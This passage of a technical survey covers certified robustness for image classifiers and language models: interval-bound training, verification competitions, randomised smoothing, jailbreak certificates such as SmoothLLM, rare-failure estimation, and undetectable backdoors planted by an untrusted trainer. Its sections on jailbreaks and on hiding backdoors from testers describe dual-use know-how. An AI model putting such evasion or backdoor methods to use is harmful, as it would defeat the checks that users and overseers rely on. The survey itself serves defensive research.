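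But the network was already safe before training. Changing b made this easier to prove and removed part of whatever the second unit contributed to accuracy. On real images, training on interval bounds alone produces networks that are easy to certify but perform poorly on unaltered inputs.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace how researchers have tried to reduce this drawback. The original interval method had to raise the perturbation limit gradually, over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. CROWN-IBP then used tighter linear bounds for the output and intervals for the intermediate layers. Training on the tightest bounds usually produces worse networks than training on looser ones. A common explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss change more abruptly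 as the weights change, so gradient steps are less effective.

Newer methods combine bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slope used earlier. Setting it to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives interval training. In the example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.524. SABR instead computes intervals over a small box around the point the attack found. If that box runs from 0.8 to 1, the margin's lower bound is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3, and training no longer has a strong reason to suppress the second unit.

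Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates still hold because a verifier checks the trained network separately, over the full perturbation set.

The two most recent methods train a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher of the same design. De Palma matches the values in the student's last hidden layer to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Interval bounds in the loss keep the student easy to verify. Adversarial training thus helps produce some of the best certified networks, even though verifiers can prove little about the teachers.

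### Attack and proof on the same network

Both papers used a seven-layer convolutional network and measured its accuracy on unaltered images, its accuracy under AutoAttack, and its proven accuracy. In the table, "PGD" marks a teacher and "mixed" marks its student. De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images for this comparison, and Melis and colleagues tried only ten images for each teacher. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

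| Dataset and limit | Training | Source | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | Melis and colleagues | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 of 10 images |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Mixed | Melis and colleagues | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | De Palma | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% of 500 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Mixed | De Palma | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% of 500 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Mixed | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
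| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | De Palma | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of 500 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mixed | De Palma | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% of 500 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mixed | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | De Palma | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% of 500 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Mixed | De Palma | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% of 500 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Mixed | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

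The students' accuracy under attack is only slightly higher than their certified accuracy. For the network from Melis and colleagues at 8/255, verification gives a lower bound of 35.84% on the true robust accuracy, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 36.69%. AutoAttack could therefore have missed adversarial examples on fewer than 1% of the test images, which is good evidence that it searches well on such networks. It may search less well on others, since the training that makes a network easy to bound could also make its gradients more useful to an attack.

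For the PGD-trained networks, the lower limit on robust accuracy from verification and the upper limit from attacks are too far apart to be informative. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's verifier proved 6 of 500 images safe, while AutoAttack failed to break 73.26% of the full test set. The true figure is probably much closer to the attack result, given how well PGD training has held up in other retests, but the proofs neither support nor contradict that result.

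The tests on ten images are even weaker evidence. Even if the verifier could certify 26% of all images, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about 5% of the time. Melis and colleagues' description of their teachers as "about zero" may also be too low for TinyImageNet, where De Palma's figure for a similar teacher is 17.4%.

De Palma's TinyImageNet student network has a certified accuracy of 32.6%, which is higher than its 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack only because the certified figure comes from the first 500 test images, which were easier than average. Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 27.88% for the same network.

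Making the students certifiable mainly lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, De Palma's student is 23 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on these images but only about 5 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

The gap is even wider between the best networks of each kind. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a network designed so that its output can never change faster than its input. SortNet has 54.84% accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network at the top of RobustBench has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, though its size and extra training images account for part of the difference.

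AutoAttack would have to overstate the leading network's robust accuracy by more than 33 points for the true figure to be as low as the one proved for SortNet. An error that large seems unlikely, because retests of plain PGD training have lowered its measured accuracy by only a few points. The adversarially trained network is probably the better choice for a developer who wants the most correct answers under attack. The certified network is better when a particular answer must come with a proof, provided its owner can tolerate many more errors on ordinary inputs.

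Certified accuracy at the larger limit, 8/255, has improved slowly. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each of four training methods on each dataset and limit, and found that most published results had used poor settings. At 8/255, the methods differed only modestly, and the original interval method still gave some of the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy when ordinary accuracy mattered more.

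They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results on the test set were always worse. Choosing settings on the test images doesn't invalidate the proofs for those images, but it makes certified accuracy too optimistic a forecast for new images.

### What verifiers handled in 2026

The seventh annual verification competition, held in July 2026, set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, and 13 programs took part. Each problem asked for a proof or a counterexample within a time limit, often a few minutes or less. The networks varied greatly in size and type:

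| Task | Type of network | Weights | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Residual convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | Residual convolutional | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
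| Generated road images | Convolutional and transformer | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, convolutional | 138 million | 1–150,528 |

The organisers set these problems, but a program could run out of time on any of them. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change and the road-image networks have only five inputs to vary. In the sentence task, the proof covers only a small classifier, not the much larger language model that converts each sentence into numbers.

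The vision transformers are much smaller than VGG-16 but are hard to verify because they contain many operations besides ReLUs. The team that proposed them reduced them to two or three layers and allowed changes of only 1/255. It kept only images for which PGD with 1,000 restarts had found no adversarial example and simple linear bounds had failed to prove robustness. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 366 million weights, more than twice as many as the largest network in the competition, and is tested against changes of up to 8/255.

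Even networks trained for verification can exhaust a verifier's time. For one set of competition problems, Kaulen trained six such networks and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts. Two of the networks, both for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, had these results:

| Network | Unaltered | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
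| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may be more robust. If every undecided image were safe, the standard network's robust accuracy would be 72.62% and the wide network's would be 74.61%. A developer who compared only certified accuracy might discard the more robust network because it was harder to analyse.

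Allowing more time settles some of these cases but requires much more computation. In the study by Kaulen and colleagues, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same ranking of the best trade-offs.

A certificate also depends on the verifier being free of programming errors. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers often do not know the right answer. When two programs give conflicting results, the organisers accept the claim of safety unless the other program produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore include some networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD, and others built from logic puzzles with known answers. These checks are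 more important because the developers of vibecheck, the program in second place, produced its code mostly with an AI coding assistant over two months. Passing the checks is evidence, but not proof, that a verifier is sound.

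## Guarantees from random noise, and what certificates leave out

Verifiers that work through a network's formulas struggle with large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by ignoring the formulas. It adds random noise to each of many copies of an input, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, but the network on its own may be as fragile as before. Two groups had already proved guarantees of this kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest one the method allows.

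### How a vote among noisy copies gives a certificate

The noise adds an independent random amount to every input value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the leading class. If p is above one half, the vote stays the same for every change to the input whose Euclidean length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 2.326, so the certified radius R is about 1.16. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to that radius could change 100 colour values by about 30/255 each.

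The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original input and one around the attacked input. The clouds overlap, so the network's answers on the original cloud limit what it can answer on the other. In the worst case, the network's errors all lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the input, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If p is 0.99, this boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. Moving the input a distance d brings the centre d/σ standard deviations closer, so the leading class keeps a probability of at least

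Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).

For a move of 1.0, this is Φ(0.326), or about 63%. At a distance of 1.16 it falls to 50%, and the guarantee ends. The proof allows for the worst possible network, so it needs no information about the weights or the design. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no method could certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the worst-case network fails just beyond this one.

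Szegedy and colleagues had found random noise to be a poor test of robustness because it rarely hits the small pockets where a network fails. Smoothing works for the same reason, since a pocket that few noisy copies hit cannot change the vote. The earlier model with a single input from −1 to 1 is wrong only between 0.6 and 0.7, and we can assume it is also right on inputs outside −1 to 1. With σ = 0.5, about 5% of the noisy copies of 0.2 land in the interval where the model is wrong, which gives a certified radius of about 0.81. That radius includes the whole interval, so the smoothed classifier is robust around 0.2 even though the model is not. At 0.65, for example, the model is still wrong, but the vote is right because only 8% of the copies land in that interval.

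### Confidence, cost and the cap on the radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. Their program uses 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with 99.9% confidence. If the network assigns 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to that class, the lower bound is just above 0.99. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains.

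Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong through unlucky sampling. Over 10,000 images, this could produce ten wrong certificates on average. A correct verifier has no such risk. But this chance of error is known in advance, unlike the chance that a gradient attack misses an adversarial example.

A finite sample also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same class, the highest lower bound on p at error rate α is α^(1/n), which is below 1. The table gives the resulting maximum radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

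| Noisy copies | Best lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

The cap applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, whose true radius is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph, so they certified only 500, about 15 hours of work. Classifying a photograph without certifying it takes far fewer noisy copies. A vote among 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but for 12% of photographs it was too close for the system to answer. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit this by making a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote near a tie. The system then declines to answer, although the certificate remains true.

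More noise extends the radius but makes the copies harder to classify. These were the best ImageNet results at each radius:

| Certified radius | σ | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

None of these radii covers the ImageNet leaderboard's limit of 4/255 per colour value. Changing all 150,528 colour values of a photograph by that amount moves it a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. The certified accuracies above and the leaderboard's accuracies under attack therefore assume different threat models, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

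### Adversarial training improves the vote, and noise supplies the proof

Smoothing works well only if the network can classify noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added an attack to the training. At each PGD step, they averaged the network's probabilities over several noisy copies of the image and changed the image to lower the average for the correct class. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the attacked image.

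Cohen and colleagues had already tried an attack that averaged the losses of the noisy copies, and found it ineffective. A small example shows why it matters whether an attack averages before or after computing the loss. Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies. One change to the image gives the correct class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.001, and another gives it 0.4 on every copy. The average loss is 2.31 for the first change and 0.92 for the second, so an attack that averages losses picks the first, even though two of the three copies are still classified correctly. Salman and colleagues' attack averages the probabilities, which gives 0.66 and 0.40, so it picks the second change, which causes all three copies to be misclassified.

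On CIFAR-10, with networks of the same design, certified accuracy rose at every radius:

| Certified radius | Trained on noise | Trained on noise and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Salman and colleagues' adversarial training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5. The certificates behind both figures come from Cohen and colleagues' noise argument. Salman and colleagues call their adversarial training a heuristic that proves nothing by itself. If the training attack had been weak, fewer images would have qualified for certificates, but those certificates would have been just as valid.

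The table is also unusually clean evidence that adversarial training does some good. Gradient masking can inflate accuracy under attack but not these figures, because the certification program uses no gradients and only counts answers on noisy copies. The choice of training attack still matters, since Salman and colleagues got noticeably lower certified accuracy with standard adversarial training, which attacks the network alone.

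### Guarantees for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255, as a pixel value can, so certificates for text assume a limit on how many tokens, words or characters an attacker may change. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse.

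*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies robustness with both attacks and proofs. The attacks targeted three models with 50 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection. With defences that don't use randomness, the models refused at most 2% of the attacked requests. With three defences that randomly alter the prompt, they refused 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues do not accept the higher figures as evidence of robustness. They suspect that the randomness merely hindered the attack's search, because the attack could add 20 tokens, which is enough to make a harmful request look harmless.

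They then computed lower bounds for a safety detector, a classifier that flags harmful prompts. The detector judges many randomly altered copies of a prompt and raises an alarm if the share it flags is above a threshold. Each possible copy has one probability of being generated from the original prompt and another of being generated from the attacked prompt. The detector's flag rate on copies of the original is known, but in the worst case it flags mainly the copies that the attack makes rare. The calculation therefore selects those copies first, as in a knapsack problem, until their total probability under the original prompt equals the known flag rate. Their total probability under the attacked prompt is the lowest flag rate the attacker could achieve.

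The simplest kind of noise blanks out each token with probability β. If the attacker changes d tokens, a copy hides the whole change with probability β^d, so the flag rate can fall by at most 1 − β^d. Suppose the noise blanks 90% of tokens, the detector flags 99% of the copies of a harmful prompt, and the threshold is 50%. Changing six tokens can lower the rate only to 52%, but changing seven could lower it to 47%, so the certificate covers six changes. This requires the detector to recognise a harmful prompt from about a tenth of its tokens. If the noise blanked only half the tokens, even one change could lower the rate to 49%, so there would be no certificate.

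Chen and colleagues got their best results by replacing tokens with random ones instead of blanks. With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and the attacker confined to a padded area after the request, it covered an average of 6.41. The proof makes no assumption about how the detector works, but it covers only the detector. Chen and colleagues give a similar bound for the language model's own answers, but expect it to be difficult to use in practice. The attacks and proofs also can't be combined to bound one figure from both sides, as they were for image classifiers, because the attacks measured refusals and the proofs count tolerated edits.

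SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and others proposed in 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion weights each and found that attacks succeeded less often with each change, but their success rate never reached zero. They instead assume that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes, and estimate ε from measured attacks.

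In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, the attacker wrote 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve gives k = 6 and ε = 0.05. They conclude that ten copies are enough to block the attack with 95% probability. Their formula gives well over 99%, so the sampling is not the weak point. If a new attack survived six or more changes 60% of the time, the same formula would guarantee the defence only about a 34% success rate. Their threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the random changes. The result is useful for predicting how the defence will perform against known attacks, but it cannot rule out better attacks.

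*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model's answer against a limited number of word substitutions. The method cuts a text down to its most important words, makes many copies with some of those words replaced by similar ones, and counts the model's answers. The certificate applies to the shortened text. The number of substitutions it covers depends on a factor γ between 0 and 1, which describes how well the replacements preserve the meaning. If the shortened text has 20 words, each copy keeps two of them unchanged, and one of two possible answers has a probability of 0.95, the formula certifies five substitutions with γ = 1 and thirteen with γ = 0.5. If γ is set too low, the certificate covers changes that could alter the answer. The method also discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, and the proof that this increases the number of certified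 substitutions assumes that it favours the leading answer.

Conversations are harder still to certify because small risks accumulate. If a model stays safe with 95% probability in each turn, the guarantee for the whole conversation falls to 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, tried to slow this decline. They let an attacker make up to five character edits to a reference message in each turn. They grouped 500 safe conversations into clusters, then estimated how likely a conversation is to stay safe within its cluster, stay safe when it moves to another, and keep most of its distance from the unsafe region.

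| Model | Turns | Bound from multiplying turns | Liu and colleagues' bound | Safe under a gradual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

The last column comes from Crescendo, a jailbreak that escalates its requests over several turns. Liu and colleagues say the gap above their bounds confirms that the bounds hold in practice, but this is weak evidence, because Crescendo goes beyond the permitted character edits and a stronger attack within them might still do better. Their estimates also rest on only 100 samples per cluster. Even if all 100 were safe, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of staying safe is above 97% per turn, or 74% over ten turns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of safe conversations may not include the states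 an attacker would steer towards.

Of the four methods, only Chen and colleagues' has a proof comparable to those for images, and it covers two to six tokens. The other three depend on quantities that researchers have estimated from known attacks or ordinary text.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate does not cover changes outside its perturbation set, and for text this gap is large. An attacker can usually rewrite a whole message, so a guarantee that covers changes to only two tokens restricts very little. Small pixel limits keep most pictures recognisable, but the number of edits to a text is a poor guide to how much its meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete paraphrase can leave it intact.

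A certificate also covers only the inputs within a certain radius of the one it was computed for. A system could certify each image as it arrives, but users would have to wait two minutes for each answer. An attacker may also have altered the image before the system certifies it. The certificate can still help, because if the attacker changed the image by less than the certified radius, the original would have received the same answer.

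However, that answer may be wrong, even when the certified radius is large. Cohen and colleagues' program certifies whichever class gets the most votes, without checking it against the correct label. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture would always get the largest possible certificate. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires labels, which a system in use does not have. An attacker who may exceed the certified radius can even push an image far enough into the wrong class that the program certifies the wrong answer.

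Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate whose proof is correct. The proofs assume exact numbers, but computers usually keep only about 7 or 16 significant digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples at the edge of certified radii. On a small, ordinarily trained network for handwritten digits, a mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of the 9,671 images they attacked. β-CROWN, a component of the program that won the 2026 verification competition, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on an even smaller network. Against randomised smoothing, the attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of digits, although the stated error rate was 0.1%.

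Many of these violations are tiny, and in one the rounding error was in the thirteenth decimal place. For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues also measured the size of each change with ordinary rounded arithmetic, so some of the adversarial examples may lie just outside the radius. When they applied a stricter measure to linear classifiers, their highest success rate on digits fell from 23.24% to 0.16%.

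But rounding can cause much larger errors. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a case where smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 even though an adversarial example lay at a distance of 0.8. They used the same weakness to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10.

Reducing every radius by a small safety margin is not enough, since Jin and colleagues built linear classifiers that failed even within the radius minus 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation and reports the lower limit for the radius. When they used it, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. Voráček and Hein's corrected version of smoothing runs at almost the same speed on ordinary digital images and gives very similar certificates. These faults therefore seem fixable with little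 loss of speed or certificate quality, provided that developers apply the fixes.

### The case for certifying small changes

Critics can reasonably ask whether certification is worth the effort. Real attackers rarely have to keep their changes within the small limits that certificates cover, and certification greatly reduces accuracy.

Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for systems where security matters. Carlini and colleagues made much the same argument for testing with small pixel changes, and it holds whenever the real attacker can make every change in the small perturbation set. A certificate rules out failures caused by small changes to one input, so larger changes need other tests.

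A better attack erased MeanSparse's apparent gain on CIFAR-10, but no new attack can reduce a correctly computed certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues describe certified defences as an attempt to escape the "cat-and-mouse game" between new defences and new attacks, and these defences do escape it within a stated perturbation set.

Researchers can use certificates as an independent check on attacks and on the gains from adversarial training, even when no real attacker keeps to the changes a certificate covers. These benefits justify the work for image classifiers, but the case is currently weaker for language models. A guarantee that holds for up to two changed tokens might help a filter that looks for lightly edited copies of known harmful text, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who can write a new prompt.

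## Theoretical limits on showing robustness by testing

Developers of language models have to rely mainly on tests because certificates cover so few of the inputs a model may receive. Passed tests support a precise conclusion about the failure rate only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests drawn independently from one source. If its true failure rate were p, it would pass them all with probability (1 − p)^10,000. This probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

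A service that answers 10 million requests a day could pass 10,000 tests in a row and still fail 3,000 times a day. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a formula for the chance of at least one failure in use. If every failure rate is assumed equally likely before testing, a model that has passed m tests without failing will fail at least once in the next n uses with probability n/(m + n + 1). After 10,000 clean tests, that probability is 1% for 100 uses, 50% for 10,000 uses and 99% for a million. Clean tests therefore make a failure in use unlikely only if they greatly outnumber the uses, which is rare for a popular product.

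These figures do not apply to an attacker, who can find one failing input and send it every time. Even if only one in a trillion images in a perturbation set caused a failure, a set of 10³⁷⁸⁰ images would contain about 10³⁷⁶⁸ failing images. A tester could instead run an attack on 10,000 random images. If it never succeeded, the 0.03% limit would apply only to that attack's success rate on similar images, but a better attack could still succeed far more often.

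### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Random testing cannot distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because a test of any practical size will almost always find no failures in either case. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that could. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. A model failed when it ranked a chosen token as the most likely to come next. To learn the true failure rates, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each source, then chose tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, which is usually too few for random sampling to find any failures.

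Importance sampling tests inputs that are likely to cause the failure more often than they would normally occur, then gives them less weight to compensate. Suppose the inputs are random six-digit strings and the model fails only on 123456, so its failure rate is one in a million. A sampler that puts the right digit in each place half the time produces 123456 about once in 64 runs. This is 15,625 times as often as random sampling would, so each failure is counted as 1/15,625 of a failure, and the estimated failure rate averages one in a million.

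The sampler must still find the failure; otherwise the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower such an estimate is essentially adversarial training, since it means finding bad inputs and training on them.

Their other approach extrapolates from the values inside the network. Suppose a failure needs two unusual internal signals at once, and each signal occurs once in 10,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, each would appear six or seven times, but the two would probably never appear together. If they are independent, multiplying their rates gives the correct failure rate, one in 100 million, even if no failing input was found. If they tend to occur together, the estimate is too low. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the network's final internal values into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion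 combinations.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in these experiments, and both beat random sampling. But extrapolation could in principle work even when no search can find a failing input. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit code and is infeasible to reverse. If a model failed only on inputs with one particular code, nobody could find a failing input, but anyone who knew how the model worked could estimate the failure rate as one in 2²⁵⁶.

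Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the methods on the same models with a score that needs no such adjustment. For the rarest failures, the search-based methods often returned zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate the rate. Their own method approaches a failure in stages and estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, so twenty stages with a chance of one half each give a failure rate of about one in a million. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates. An overestimate may be preferable if missing a catastrophe would do more harm than a false alarm.

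Parulekar and Liu also describe two methods that help developers predict rare failures under ordinary use. Jones and others (2025) use a small set of test queries to forecast how the risk of rare failures grows with wider use. Angell and others (2026) estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer if someone repeats the same prompt. Each estimate still depends on the assumed inputs.

Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might encounter. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so the probability of drawing a particular 20-token prompt at random is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. An estimate would have to be accurate at that scale to rule out even one failing prompt, and their experiments covered probabilities only down to 10⁻⁹.

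### Why exact verification can be slow

A complete verifier does not depend on how the inputs are sampled, but it may take too long. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked fast, as an adversarial example can. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

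One way to prove this is to turn logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle asks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − max(0, c − a − b)

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A network can compute this with one ReLU per condition, add up the results, and give a wrong answer only if every condition holds. A few more units exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The network then has an adversarial example exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would be a fast puzzle solver.

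Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast attack can be guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists, because the failure of such an attack would prove the network robust. Li and colleagues report that, under the same assumption, no fast verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius for every network.

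These theorems concern methods that must work on every possible network, including networks built from the hardest puzzles, so they do not determine how long it takes to verify a particular network. For example, Katz and others proved several properties of networks intended for use on board aircraft, even though each network had 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify. The evidence that ordinarily trained networks are slow to verify comes from experiments rather than from NP-completeness.

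### Flaws that a malicious trainer can hide

Someone could also put a hard puzzle into a network on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company delivers the classifier and keeps a secret key, with which it can change any input slightly and get whatever answer it wants. Without the key, no efficient test can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. The hidden mechanism is called a backdoor, and the proofs come in two versions:

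| What the tester can see | Which classifiers | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier's answers | Any | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| All the weights and training data | Two types with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden group in a random network, are hard |

In the first version, a tester who can read the weights might notice the added mechanism, but cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. In the second version, the company can run the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

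Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If the method is open to an undetectable backdoor, a company using it can deliver a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input but passes every efficient test about as often as a robust one. An efficient attack would be about equally likely to fail on either classifier, so its failure would barely change the odds that the delivered classifier is robust.

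Certificates remain valid under this result. A verifier that never certifies wrongly would not certify a backdoored classifier against changes of the size the backdoor uses. If it could quickly certify the robust classifiers against the same changes, it would tell the two apart. So if a backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can read the weights, no efficient verifier can certify the robust classifiers against changes of that size.

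The customer also can't count on further training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient steps never change it, whatever the loss. A customer who tried to train such a network would become suspicious, however. Adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise a backdoor that relies on small enough changes to them, but a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

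The second version also has a weakness as an argument about robustness. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that for the construction based on lattices, an attacker without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. The same attack must also work on honestly trained classifiers of that type, or it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. So the company has hidden a flaw in a classifier that was already fragile, which is much less alarming than making a fragile classifier look robust.

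Bogdanov and colleagues give a construction for deep networks in which the key does provide a large advantage. Even someone with unlimited computing power could detect the construction only with a small probability. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range. Someone with the key can find pairs of different inputs that receive almost identical outputs. These collisions could matter in a system that compares faces or fingerprints, but they are the opposite of adversarial examples, in which a small change to the input alters the answer.

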